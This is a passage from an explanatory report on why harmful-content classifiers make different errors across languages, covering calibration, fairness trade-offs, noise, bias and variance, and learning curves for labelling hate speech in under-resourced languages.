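TPR measures protection per hateful post, but readers may care about how much missed hate people see. Before any change, a person who read all 100,000 posts in B would see 365 hateful posts that the classifier had missed, compared with 1,100 in A. B's low TPR is bad for the targets of those 365 posts, but B's speakers as a whole still see less hate than A's.

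### Reading a pair of error rates

A test that measures both rates in two languages narrows down the possible causes of a gap.

| Compared with the other language | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Lower TPR, lower FPR | Lower prevalence, scores that run too low, a stricter cutoff, or a model too unsure to give high scores |
| Lower TPR, higher FPR | A model that separates harmful from harmless posts less well |
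| Higher TPR, higher FPR | Higher prevalence, scores that run too high, or a looser cutoff |
| Any gap on translations of the same posts | Something other than a difference in prevalence |

If harmful posts are equally easy to tell from harmless ones in both languages, a change in prevalence, score level or cutoff moves the TPR and the FPR in the same direction. The worked case in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* behaves this way at every shared cutoff. So if one language has a lower TPR and a higher FPR than the other, the classifier is worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones in that language.

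The first row is harder to interpret, because a classifier that reads a language poorly can also produce that pattern. Suppose language C has the same 2% prevalence as A, but its classifier is less able to tell harmful posts from harmless ones and gives only 400 posts a score of 90%. TPR would be 18% and FPR 0.04%, both lower than in A. Qwen3Guard's few wrongful flags and great many misses in Hindi written in Latin script could result from poor reading of this kind or from scores that are too low. The AUC helps distinguish the two explanations because it doesn't depend on the cutoff.

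Error rates alone can't show whether a language's scores are low or its cutoff is strict. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, points out that subtracting a fixed amount from every score in a language is mathematically the same as giving that language its own cutoff. It also notes that such a shift can't equalise two languages whose score distributions have different shapes.

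Translated test sets offer the cleanest check. In the invented example, B has a lower TPR because 73% of its harmful posts fall in the uncertain band, against 55% of A's. If a test contains the same posts in both languages, the same share of them should be uncertain, and Reich's mechanism creates no gap. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers of PolyGuardPrompts, a common test for guard models, built it by translating English safety data.

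Gaps between languages appear even when the test items are matched. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran 25 open models on such items in 14 languages. On PolyGuardPrompts, accuracy was 4.4 to 7.5 points lower than in English in the eight languages into which the test's developers had translated it. Prevalence could explain this only indirectly, if a model trained on real traffic learned that hate is rare in some language and kept giving that language low scores on a test where hate is common.

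The translations explain part of it. Du and colleagues used a language model to translate PolyGuardPrompts into five more languages, and in four of them accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 1.9 points. Because the choice of languages could also explain these small drops, they compared human and machine translations of the same items on two other tests, of reading comprehension and logical inference. Models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. A developer who machine-translates an English test may therefore find a small gap when human translations would have shown a large one.

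### How far real classifiers meet the assumptions

Reich's model assumes that the lender makes the best possible prediction from its data, that a given score means the same risk in both groups, and that one cutoff applies to everyone.

Multilingual classifiers don't make the best possible predictions. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared toxicity classifiers that classify posts in the original language with pipelines that first translate the posts into English. In 13 of 16 languages, the best pipeline had a higher AUC than the best direct classifier trained on other data. Translation cannot add information about a post and often loses some, so the direct classifiers must have failed to use information in the original text.

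Du and colleagues found the same pattern in decision models, which answer a fixed question, such as whether a request is harmful, by giving a probability for each option. The eight models built on a language model called Qwen3.8 were on average 15.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while those built on Gemma 4 were only 4.0 points less accurate. Both groups were tested on the same Tamil items, so missing information about each case doesn't explain most of the larger drop. To reduce errors like these, the platform needs a better model rather than more context from the thread around each post.

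Calibration is also worse outside English. Across all tasks, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, but their confidence (the probability they gave to their chosen answer) fell by only 1.8. On content safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. The largest mismatch was on safety tasks in Swahili, where accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence by only about 3. Figures for a single language are rough because each language had at most 100 items per test. The overall pattern is firmer, since confidence fell less than accuracy in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

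Studies of general question answering have found similar results. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied seven languages and found that models were best calibrated in English, whether confidence was measured from their internal probabilities, the consistency of their answers or their stated certainty. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) covers more than 100 languages and reports an average calibration error for Llama 3 of 23.1% outside English and 4.6% in English. The model's later intermediate layers gave a better signal of confidence than its last one, which is further evidence that the final scores don't use all the information available in the model.

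Scores can also be wrong in a language with plenty of data. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, used Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of comments, to score German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English translations. The median was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Translation might have softened the language, so they did the same with Italian tweets, whose scores barely changed. At the recommended cutoff of 0.7, a platform would have removed about ten times as many of the German originals as of their English translations. In a smaller check described in *From One to Many* (2024), 34 of 50 clearly toxic English sentences scored higher when translated into Portuguese. Neither prevalence nor scarce data explains these high scores, which give a language more protection but also more wrongful removals.

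Developers can easily overlook such shifts because many of them report AUC separately for each language. For instance, *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages, and reports that a version trained only on English and Spanish had a mean AUC of 0.82 over 30 languages. That is a good result for ranking posts within a language. But halving every score in one of those languages would leave its AUC unchanged, and a shared cutoff would then catch far fewer posts in that language.

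Du and colleagues chose confidence cutoffs so that, in English, 95% of the answers a model was confident enough to give were right. With the same cutoffs, 90.6% were right in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate in Tamil was twice the English rate.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, studied the opposite problem, correct answers that fall below the confidence cutoff. They sent 1,000 short requests in 51 languages to three commercial systems, which had to pick the user's intention from 59 options. One system correctly recognised a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English answer passed the cutoff of 0.9. Among requests that a system got right in both English and another language, the English version passed 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

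These requests had nothing to do with harm, and a choice among 59 intentions spreads probability more thinly than a yes-or-no question. But if a guard model behaves the same way, it will score a threat in Javanese as probably a threat, and the threat will stay up because the score is below the cutoff. That would lower the TPR even if prevalence didn't differ between languages and the model were well calibrated. For one of the three systems, calibration error didn't differ detectably between English and any other language, although the share of requests that passed the cutoff differed by up to 32 points.

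Machine-translating requests into English before classifying them cut the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Giving each language its own cutoff reduced the gap much less. When Yao and colleagues set each language's cutoff at the level that would keep errors at 5%, the share of requests above the cutoff was still 17.3 to 18.9 points higher in English than in the average language.

Labelled examples can help with calibration without retraining. Du and colleagues used 200 per language, only to choose a new cutoff for each, and this brought the accuracy of accepted answers back to 94.7%. But the models then accepted only 60% of cases in Tamil, against 85% in English. The new cutoffs corrected for miscalibrated scores, but the models still had more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones in Tamil.

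These results make it unlikely that prevalence is the main cause of the gaps found so far. Most of the studies use parallel items, where prevalence is equal by design, and still find large gaps. On one toxicity test with human translations, Du and colleagues found that accuracy was 37 points lower in Swahili than in English. In real traffic, any effect of prevalence would be added to these gaps, and it could widen or narrow the gap in TPR depending on which language has more hate.

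### Whether a gap caused by prevalence is unfair

Suppose a platform had the best possible scores, calibrated in every language, and the TPR was still 27% for B and 45% for A. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, would not count that gap as evidence of discrimination. They argue that a fair decision rule treats equally risky cases equally. A single cutoff on accurate scores does this, because a post with a 20% chance of being hateful stays up in either language.

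Error rates can differ between groups under such a rule because they average over all the cases on each side of the cutoff, including those far from it, and so depend on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this problem inframarginality. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) gives an extreme example in which everyone in one group has a 99% chance of reoffending, everyone in another has a 1% chance, and a court uses a cutoff of 50%. The false positive rate is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, even though the court has made no questionable decision about anyone.

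To equalise the rates by moving cutoffs, a platform has to treat posts with the same risk differently. In the invented example, it would have to remove posts in B that are harmless four times out of five, or leave up posts in A that are almost certainly hateful. A later version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), shows that fairness constraints of this sort typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal considered. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes a related argument against equalising false positive rates, which conflicts with calibration whenever base rates differ.

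The argument is arguably stronger for languages than for loans. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that when the harms and benefits of decisions stay within a community and are about the same for each person, the cutoff that is best overall is also best for each community. People who write in Amharic are mostly read by people who know Amharic, so Amharic speakers bear the harm both when threats are left up and when posts are wrongly removed. They have little to gain from a rule that removes more of their posts just to match a percentage in English.

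But the defence applies only when equal scores reflect equal risks, and often they don't. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so courts using a shared cutoff would detain some women who were less risky than men they released. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore recommend taking sex into account. By the same reasoning, a platform should have corrected Perspective's German scores or given German its own cutoff.

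Calibration isn't enough either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants, so it scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its scores may be perfectly calibrated, but it still turns away good borrowers who live in risky areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that an inexperienced designer can do the same harm by leaving out important predictors. A classifier that recognises only scattered words of Amharic has much the same problem. It may correctly estimate that 20% of the posts with a certain word are hateful, but it can't separate those posts from the rest.

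Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, offer a different defence of equal error rates. They argue that under an ordinary cutoff, a disadvantaged group bears the burden of the model's uncertainty. A rule that requires equal rates moves this "burden of uncertainty" to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. This incentive works only if better data is the cheapest way to comply. A platform could also comply by lowering its cutoff in B, or by making its classifier worse in A. Reich rejects making predictions worse for the higher-mean group.

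Affirmative information largely avoids the dispute. It keeps the single cutoff that Corbett-Davies and Goel favour, and it is one way to get the most accurate risk estimates possible, which they also want. They would still disagree with their opponents about any gap left once gathering better information costs more than it is worth. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* proposes a middle course, which is to object only to the part of the error-rate gap that the difference in base rates cannot justify.

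Another argument for unequal cutoffs doesn't depend on error rates. The argument for a single cutoff assumes that mistakes do equal harm everywhere, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in harm may justify different cutoffs. Failing to detect a call to violence in a country at war can lead to deaths. The platform should then use a lower cutoff in that country's languages even if their TPR already matches that of English.

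### A prediction nobody has tested

No published study appears to have tested Reich's result on a multilingual harmful-content classifier. Calibration studies come closest, but they use parallel items, which remove the difference in prevalence between languages that the result is about. Studies of real traffic have that difference, but they often report average precision, which summarises precision over all cutoffs. Precision depends on prevalence, so average precision can't show whether Reich's pattern is present.

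Sample size is a serious obstacle. Researchers would need about 110 harmful posts in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between A and B. At the prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues measured for English in 2026, they would have to label about 58,000 random tweets to find that many. That audit's random English sample contained 58 hateful tweets out of 30,000.

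A good test would check calibration in each language, then compare TPR and FPR at one cutoff. To try Reich's remedy, the researchers could give the classifier the surrounding thread for posts in the lower-prevalence language while keeping the number of labelled posts fixed. A second version would get more labelled posts but no threads. If Reich's mechanism causes the gap, the threads should raise the TPR and leave the FPR below that of the other language. If the extra labels raise the TPR just as much, the classifier had not been correctly using information already in the text.

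## Which errors more data can remove

"More data" for Amharic could mean three things. A platform could pay Amharic speakers to label more posts. It could give the classifier more information about each post, such as its thread, the author's history, an attached image or a note on local slang. Or it could collect ordinary unlabelled Amharic text and continue pretraining the classifier's underlying language model on it.

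Strictly speaking, only more information about each post counts as affirmative information. In Reich's lending experiment, affirmative information lowered the mean squared error of predictions for group L only slightly, from 0.098 to 0.092, but this was enough to raise the group's true positive rate at many cutoffs.

### Information about each post

The post "Keep the hell out" answers a question about a film's title, but it looks hostile without that question. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* to explain why they had 10,000 English news comments rated a second time, by annotators who could also see the comment that each one answered. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic changed for 33.9% of the comments, and it usually fell. The majority verdict changed for only about 5%. Some of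 this change is probably chance, because different people did the two rounds of rating.

Context can also make a comment look worse. *Toxicity Detection* (2020), an earlier experiment of the same kind, notes that the two effects can partly cancel out in the overall share of toxic comments. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), annotators labelled 6,846 replies as hate, neutral or "counter-hate" (challenging someone else's hate). Some labels changed when annotators could see the comment being answered.

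A classifier won't necessarily use context well. Xenos and colleagues gave Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, the earlier comment along with the one to be scored. This reduced its errors only on comments where context had clearly changed the human ratings, and these were too rare to affect the average. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that language models can misuse the earlier comment. Given only the reply, Claude Haiku flagged 68% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of toxic replies to civil ones. Given the earlier comment too, it flagged 69% and 73%, so it now flagged toxic replies less often after toxic comments than after civil ones. Context shifted human ratings in the opposite direction.

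Fetching threads for context costs money, and most posts don't need it. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict from a comment alone whether context would change its rating, with an AUC of 0.80. A platform could use such a model to decide which threads to fetch.

### Why pretraining text can act like information

A model loses the information in a text it cannot read, most clearly when its tokeniser doesn't cover the script. In *UNKs Everywhere*, Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020) built a separate vocabulary for each language and counted how many of its tokens multilingual BERT, a widely used Google model of the time, could not represent, even in pieces. The share was 0% for English, 75% for Sinhala and 86% for Amharic. The model replaced all such tokens with the same "unknown" marker. If a threat and a greeting both reach a classifier as a row of identical markers, no number of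 labelled examples will teach it to tell them apart.

Newer tokenisers mostly avoid losing unfamiliar words by breaking them into characters or bytes. This makes sequences longer, which is a milder problem because no text is lost. A short review in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) notes that the same content can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, but that the number of tokens per word doesn't reliably predict model performance.

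Information can also get lost after tokenisation. The last layer of a classifier receives only a list of numbers, called a representation, that the rest of the network computes from the post. If the network learned little Amharic in pretraining, hateful and harmless Amharic posts may get nearly the same numbers. The last layer then does as badly as if the words were missing. More pretraining text can make the numbers for the two kinds of post more distinct, which has the same effect as affirmative information even though the platform has learned nothing new about any post. Labelled examples could in principle do this too, if the developer trains the whole network on them, but teaching a language this way is expensive.

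*AfroXLMR-Social* (Belay, Azime and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of more pretraining text with the labels fixed. The researchers continued pretraining a model for African languages on 3.56 million sentences from X and news sites, then trained it on the same hate speech labels as before. Over 14 languages, its average macro F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and TPR, averaged over the categories) rose from 65.2 to 69.8. It rose from 53.4 to 77.9 in Yoruba and from 73.5 to 78.6 in Amharic, but did not improve in Hausa, Somali or Swahili. The amount of new text doesn't explain the difference, since Hausa had almost nine times as much as Yoruba. The original model may already have handled Hausa and Swahili well enough, since both scored above 80, but that can't explain Somali, which stayed at 56.

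### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) shows how the kinds of data relate to the kinds of error. If many developers each drew their own training set of the same size and trained the same type of model on it, most of their classifiers would give the same typical answer for any given post.

- **Noise** is the error that the best possible classifier would still make with the same inputs. It comes from missing information, and also from annotators who label similar posts differently.
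- **Bias** is the extra error that arises when the typical answer differs from the best possible one, because this type of model can't fit the pattern. It has nothing to do with prejudice.
- **Variance** is the error that arises because individual classifiers stray from the typical answer, depending on which examples they happened to get.

The expected error in each group is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, so the gap between two groups is

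gap = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

where N, B and V are the noise, bias and variance in groups 0 and 1. More labelled examples reduce variance, new variables reduce noise, and a more flexible model reduces bias. The formula holds for the overall error rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, although for yes-or-no decisions some of the terms carry weights. For instance, variance counts negatively on posts where the typical answer is wrong, because there a classifier that strays from it is right.

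Noise can put different groups ahead on different measures. Suppose the scores in the earlier example of languages A and B were the best anyone could get from the posts. Bias and variance would then be zero, and B's entire 18-point shortfall in TPR would be noise. But the classifier gets 0.38% of all posts wrong in B, compared with 1.2% in A, because hate is rarer in B. A developer who looked only at overall error would conclude that B was the better-served language.

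Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. The best possible classifier has no bias or variance, so its gap is exactly the difference in noise, and only a difference in bias or variance could cancel that out. A separate cutoff for B can close the gap, but it counts as added bias because some decisions then depart from the best available prediction. Chen and colleagues think adding bias to close the gap makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

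### Three cases with different causes

Chen and colleagues looked for the causes of error gaps in three datasets. One contained census records for 32,561 Americans, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women did. The classifier missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, and it wrongly labelled 11.1% of the other men and 3.3% of the other women as high earners. This is Reich's pattern, since women, the group with the lower mean, had both a lower TPR and a lower FPR. However, the margin of error on the women's miss rate is as large as the gap between the men's and women's miss rates.

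Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank the gap in misses by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated that with unlimited examples the gap in misses would level off at about 4 points and the gap in false positives would stay at roughly 8. Some of the remaining error seems to come from missing variables. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the classifier missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. More detailed job categories might help separate these women from lower-paid managers.

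The second dataset held clinical notes on 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, and the classifier predicted which would die there. White patients made up 71% of the data but didn't have the lowest error rate. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but very different error rates. So neither the number of examples nor death rates explained the gaps. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that more patients would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

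Book reviews gave the opposite result. The model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 reviews, only 18% of which were for books by women. Its mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. When Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell well below that for men's. Adding more words as features lowered both errors but did not close the gap.

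Using the same method, Chen and colleagues therefore recommended more variables for the cancer patients and more examples for the book reviews. The evidence from the book reviews is stronger because they added the examples there, but they never tested adding laboratory results for the cancer patients.

### The learning curve and its floor

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples, n. For many kinds of model, it roughly follows

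error = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term is the part of the error that more examples can remove. α sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks. δ, the error that would remain with unlimited examples, consists of the noise plus any bias that a larger training set doesn't remove.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.5 in both English and an under-represented language X, and that the floor is 10% in English and 15% in X. The developer has a million English examples, so the English error is 10.1%.

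| Examples in X | Removable error | Total error in X | Gap with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 9.9 points |
| 2,500 | 2.0% | 17.0% | 6.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 16.0% | 5.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 15.1% | 5.0 points |

The first 9,600 additional labels reduce the gap by 4 points, and the next 990,000 reduce it by less than 1 point. A 5-point gap remains for X even when it has as many examples as English.

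Suppose the developer has 400 examples in X and adds the thread around each post, which lowers the floor from 15% to 12%. The error falls to 17%, the same as with 2,500 examples and no threads. To reach 17%, the developer can choose whichever is cheaper. Getting below 15%, however, requires the threads or a better model, because more labels alone cannot lower the floor.

The floor is hard to estimate from a small dataset, as Chen and colleagues warn. In the example, the error in X would be 25% with 100 examples, 22.1% with 200 and 20% with 400. Another curve, with a floor of 10%, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.29, gives 25%, 22.3% and 20% at the same sizes. No realistic test set could distinguish the two curves, but the gap with English eventually disappears on the second, while it never falls below 5 points on the first. Extrapolation can also produce implausible floors. For the book reviews,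 the fitted floors were 0.0011 for men's books and 0.0013 for women's, which would mean that with enough examples the text of a review predicts its star rating almost perfectly.

### How much a language's own examples matter

The simple curve ignores what a model learns about one language from examples in another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for this:

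error in group g ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total from all groups, and the other letters are constants that developers estimate from experiments. Adding examples from any group shrinks the τ term, but only examples from the group itself shrink the σ term. τ would be zero if a developer trained a separate classifier for every language, and σ would be zero if language made no difference to the task.

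Rolf and colleagues also analyze an intermediate case in which two groups share the same pattern, but one group's values are shifted up or down by a constant. A few examples from each group are enough to learn its shift, and the rest can come from either group. A classifier whose scores are merely too low in one language would fit this case, and a few hundred labeled examples in that language might be enough to correct it.

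The formula also determines how to divide a fixed labelling budget to minimise the average error over all posts. Each group's share of the training set should be proportional to (its share of posts × σ²)^(1/(p+1)). If σ is equal for all groups, small groups should get a larger share of the labels than their share of posts. For example, with p at 0.5, a language with 10% of the posts should get about 19% of the labels. This holds even if fairness is not a goal, because the first few thousand examples in a language reduce errors faster than the same number added to a language that already has plenty.

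Rolf and colleagues trained models on five datasets while varying each group's share of a fixed number of training examples. On photographs of animals and vehicles, nearly all of each group's improvement came from its own examples. For book reviews in two genres, examples from the other genre also helped. The overall average error hardly changed across the middle range of shares, but individual groups' errors often changed considerably. A developer who checks only the average could therefore miss a large increase in error for one language. When a group's share was very small, giving extra weight to its few examples helped image classifiers, though less than a better mix of examples did.

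Adding data from other sources can make a classifier worse. One of the datasets combined several studies of skin lesions, and 7,401 of its 16,965 training images came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Dropping that study raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. Adding a large hate speech dataset from a different platform, or one with a very different share of hateful posts, could have a similar effect.

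Rolf and colleagues also used a pilot sample to plan further data collection. They fitted the formula to 2,500 reviews from each genre, then used it to choose the mix of genres for a larger training set. On average, this mix gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than an even split or a mix that matched the population. But the recommendation was unstable across ten pilot samples, with one genre's recommended share ranging from almost 0% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost 0% to 82% for a set of 40,000. A pilot can therefore inform the next small round of labelling, but not one many times its own size.

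### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues reported that some groups don't benefit at all from a larger share of the training data. They split datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions, toxic comments and coloured digits into two subgroups in various ways, and raised one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. They fitted a straight line to the subgroup's accuracy as its share increased. The slopes on the real datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy is 14 percentage points higher when all the training examples come from the subgroup than when none do. A slope of 0 means that the subgroup's own examples improve its accuracy no more than other examples do.

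The toxic comment dataset, which is entirely in English, is the closest of these datasets to moderation. Alloula and colleagues split the comments by whether they mentioned a certain topic.

| How the comments were split | Slope, whole model trained | Slope, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Mentions race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Mentions religion | 0.031 | 0.000 |
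| Mentions gender | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| Written before or after 2017 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| At random | 0.008 | −0.001 |

When Alloula and colleagues trained the whole model, accuracy improved much more on comments about sexual orientation than on the others. When they trained only the last layer, almost no split of the data changed accuracy. So how much a group's labels help depends partly on how much of the model the developer retrains.

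None of three plausible factors consistently predicted across the datasets how much a group would gain from more data: how rare the group was in the earlier training data, how accurate the model initially was on it, and how balanced its positives and negatives were. For toxic comments, however, initial accuracy and class balance correlated strongly with the gains, so they are worth considering when developing a moderation classifier.

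The best predictor was the distance between the model's representations of the two subgroups, measured separately for toxic and harmless comments. Alloula and colleagues call this latent separation. If toxic comments from both subgroups have similar representations, examples from either subgroup help the classifier recognise toxic comments in both, but if the representations differ, it has to learn each subgroup separately. For example, a model that sorted digits into odd and even could classify digits in a colour it had never seen, because colour barely affected its representations, but it did badly on digits it had never seen.

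Distance here is total variation, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Alloula and colleagues prove that if the distance is at most ε, two classifiers that use the same representations but train on different mixes can differ in their accuracy on either subgroup by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. With an ε of 0.02 and overall accuracies 1 point apart, changing the mix could alter a subgroup's accuracy by at most 5 points. The theorem only sets an upper limit, but in the experiments larger distances did go with steeper slopes, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues trained whole models.

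Alloula and colleagues split the chest X-rays by whether the patient's language was English, which made almost no difference, but the model received only the images. None of their splits compared texts in different languages, and they leave balancing language models' training data across languages to future work. The total number of examples was also fixed, so a larger share for one subgroup meant fewer examples from the other, whereas a platform that buys Amharic labels usually keeps its English ones. The theorem still applies to any two groups, including two languages. If a model represents hateful Amharic posts much as it represents hateful English ones, the English labels already provide most of what it needs to classify the Amharic posts. If it represents them very differently, Amharic labels matter more, but they will help only if the model's representations also separate hateful Amharic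 posts from harmless ones. If they don't, adding Amharic pretraining text should come before adding labels.

### Finding the cause before paying for labels

A developer with 2,000 labelled posts in a language can train classifiers on random subsets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 posts, repeat this many times, and measure the errors on one fixed test set. Chen and colleagues averaged 50 runs at each size. If classifiers trained on different subsets of the same size often disagree, variance is high.

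The effect of the last doubling gives a rough estimate of how much error more labels could remove. If β is 0.5 and the last doubling lowered the error by 2 points, about 5 points of removable error are left. If β is 0.25, more than 10 are left, but removing half of them would take 16 times as many labels. If the last doubling made no difference, the developer should look for another cause. The next section covers learning curves measured for hate speech.

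The simplest test for missing information is to ask fluent speakers to judge the posts from the text alone, and then again with the thread. If they do well without the thread, the text contains the information and the classifier does not use it. If they do much better with the thread, the platform should give it to the classifier too. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, Arabic speakers did well from the text alone on cases that PolyGuard often got wrong, so missing context explains at most a small part of its errors. Statistical estimates of noise are a poor substitute for human readers. On the census data, the estimated upper limit on noise for men ranged from 4% to 29%, depending on the method.

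Comparing models also takes little work. Noise is the same for every model that gets the same posts, so if one model has a much smaller gap than another, the difference between the two gaps comes from bias or variance. Du and colleagues found such a difference in Tamil between models built on Qwen3.8 and models built on Gemma 4. A developer with a gap as large as Qwen3.8's should try another base model, or more Tamil pretraining text, before paying annotators.

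| Result | Likely cause | What to get |
|---|---|---|
| Errors still fall with each doubling of labels | Variance | More labelled posts in the language |
| Speakers need the thread to judge the posts | Noise | Threads, author history, images |
| Speakers judge the text well, and another model does too | Bias, or poor pretraining | A different base model or more pretraining text |
| Many tokens are unknown to the model | Information lost before classification | A tokeniser that covers the script, then pretraining text |

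Errors in one language can have several causes, which may affect different posts. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest sorting the errors into clusters, as they did with the cancer patients, and looking for clusters where the error rate is much higher for one group than for another. On a platform, a cluster might be short replies, posts with images or posts about an election. The developer can then collect the missing information for a small sample from that cluster and check whether errors fall before paying to collect it for every post.

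## What happens as labelled examples in a language are added

Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, measured how classifiers in five languages changed as they were trained on more labelled posts. They drew random training sets of twelve sizes, ranging from 10 to 2,000 tweets, from existing collections in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi. They drew ten sets of each size because a single small sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

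They trained five classifiers on each set. One started from a language model for the set's language alone. The other four started from XLM-T, a multilingual model with extra pretraining on tweets. Three of those four were first trained on 20,000 labelled English posts, with a different English dataset for each classifier. In total, they trained 3,000 classifiers.

The researchers tested each classifier on held-out tweets from the same collection and reported macro F1. F1 combines precision and TPR into a score out of 100, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. The "English first" columns in the table use an English dataset that annotators wrote to be hard for classifiers.

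| Language | Hateful share of the collection | Single-language model: 20 examples | 200 | 2,000 | English first: 20 examples | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.5% | 50 | 72 | 84 | 66 | 75 | 82 |
| Italian | 41.8% | 40 | 73 | 79 | 63 | 73 | 77 |
| Portuguese | 31.5% | 46 | 67 | 73 | 63 | 70 | 72 |
| Arabic | 22.5% | 48 | 66 | 72 | 52 | 66 | 70 |
| Hindi | 12.3% | 47 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 56 | 60 |

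The single-language Italian model gained 33 points between 20 and 200 examples, but only 6 more between 200 and 2,000. English training added up to 26 points at 20 examples. In Portuguese, a classifier with English training and 100 Portuguese examples matched a single-language model with 300. English training made little difference beyond about 200 examples, and at 2,000 the single-language models were slightly ahead in Spanish, Italian and Arabic.

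Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another before training them to detect hate speech. This helped a great deal compared with no preliminary training, but it beat preliminary training on English hate speech data only where the English posts were a poor match for the test data.

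### How far the curve can be trusted

Röttger and colleagues fitted a line to the scores, using the natural logarithm of the number of examples, N. For the single-language Spanish model the result is

macro F1 = 28.8 + 7.9 × ln(N)

Each doubling of the data adds about 5.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the Spanish classifier with English training. The first line fits very well, accounting for 92% of the variance, but it is a poor guide beyond the range of the data. It implies that going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples helps as much as going from 10 to 20, but the last doubling added only about 1 point. It also reaches a perfect score at around 8,000 examples. The measured curve was already bending away from the line, as a learning curve with a floor would.

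The single-language models for Spanish and Hindi scored 3 points apart when each was trained on 20 labelled examples, and 24 points apart at 2,000. The Spanish and Hindi datasets differ in how and when they were collected, so the gap may not be due to language alone.

The Hindi classifiers also had far fewer hateful tweets to learn from. A classifier that never flags anything would score about 47 on the Hindi test. XLM-T without English training scored exactly that until it had more than 300 examples, of which roughly 37 would have been hateful. In Spanish, 50 examples (about 20 of them hateful) took the same model to 55, compared with 37 for never flagging anything. In *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) also found that a large surplus of harmless examples often lowers performance, and that dropping some of them or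 repeating hateful ones helped.

### More Hindi and Arabic data, worse results

All these tests used tweets from the same collection as the training data. Röttger and colleagues also ran every classifier on an independent test set, *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022). Native-speaking experts prepared its 36,582 short cases in ten languages, mostly from templates. The cases include threats, slurs and dehumanising statements, along with harmless look-alikes. About 70% are hateful.

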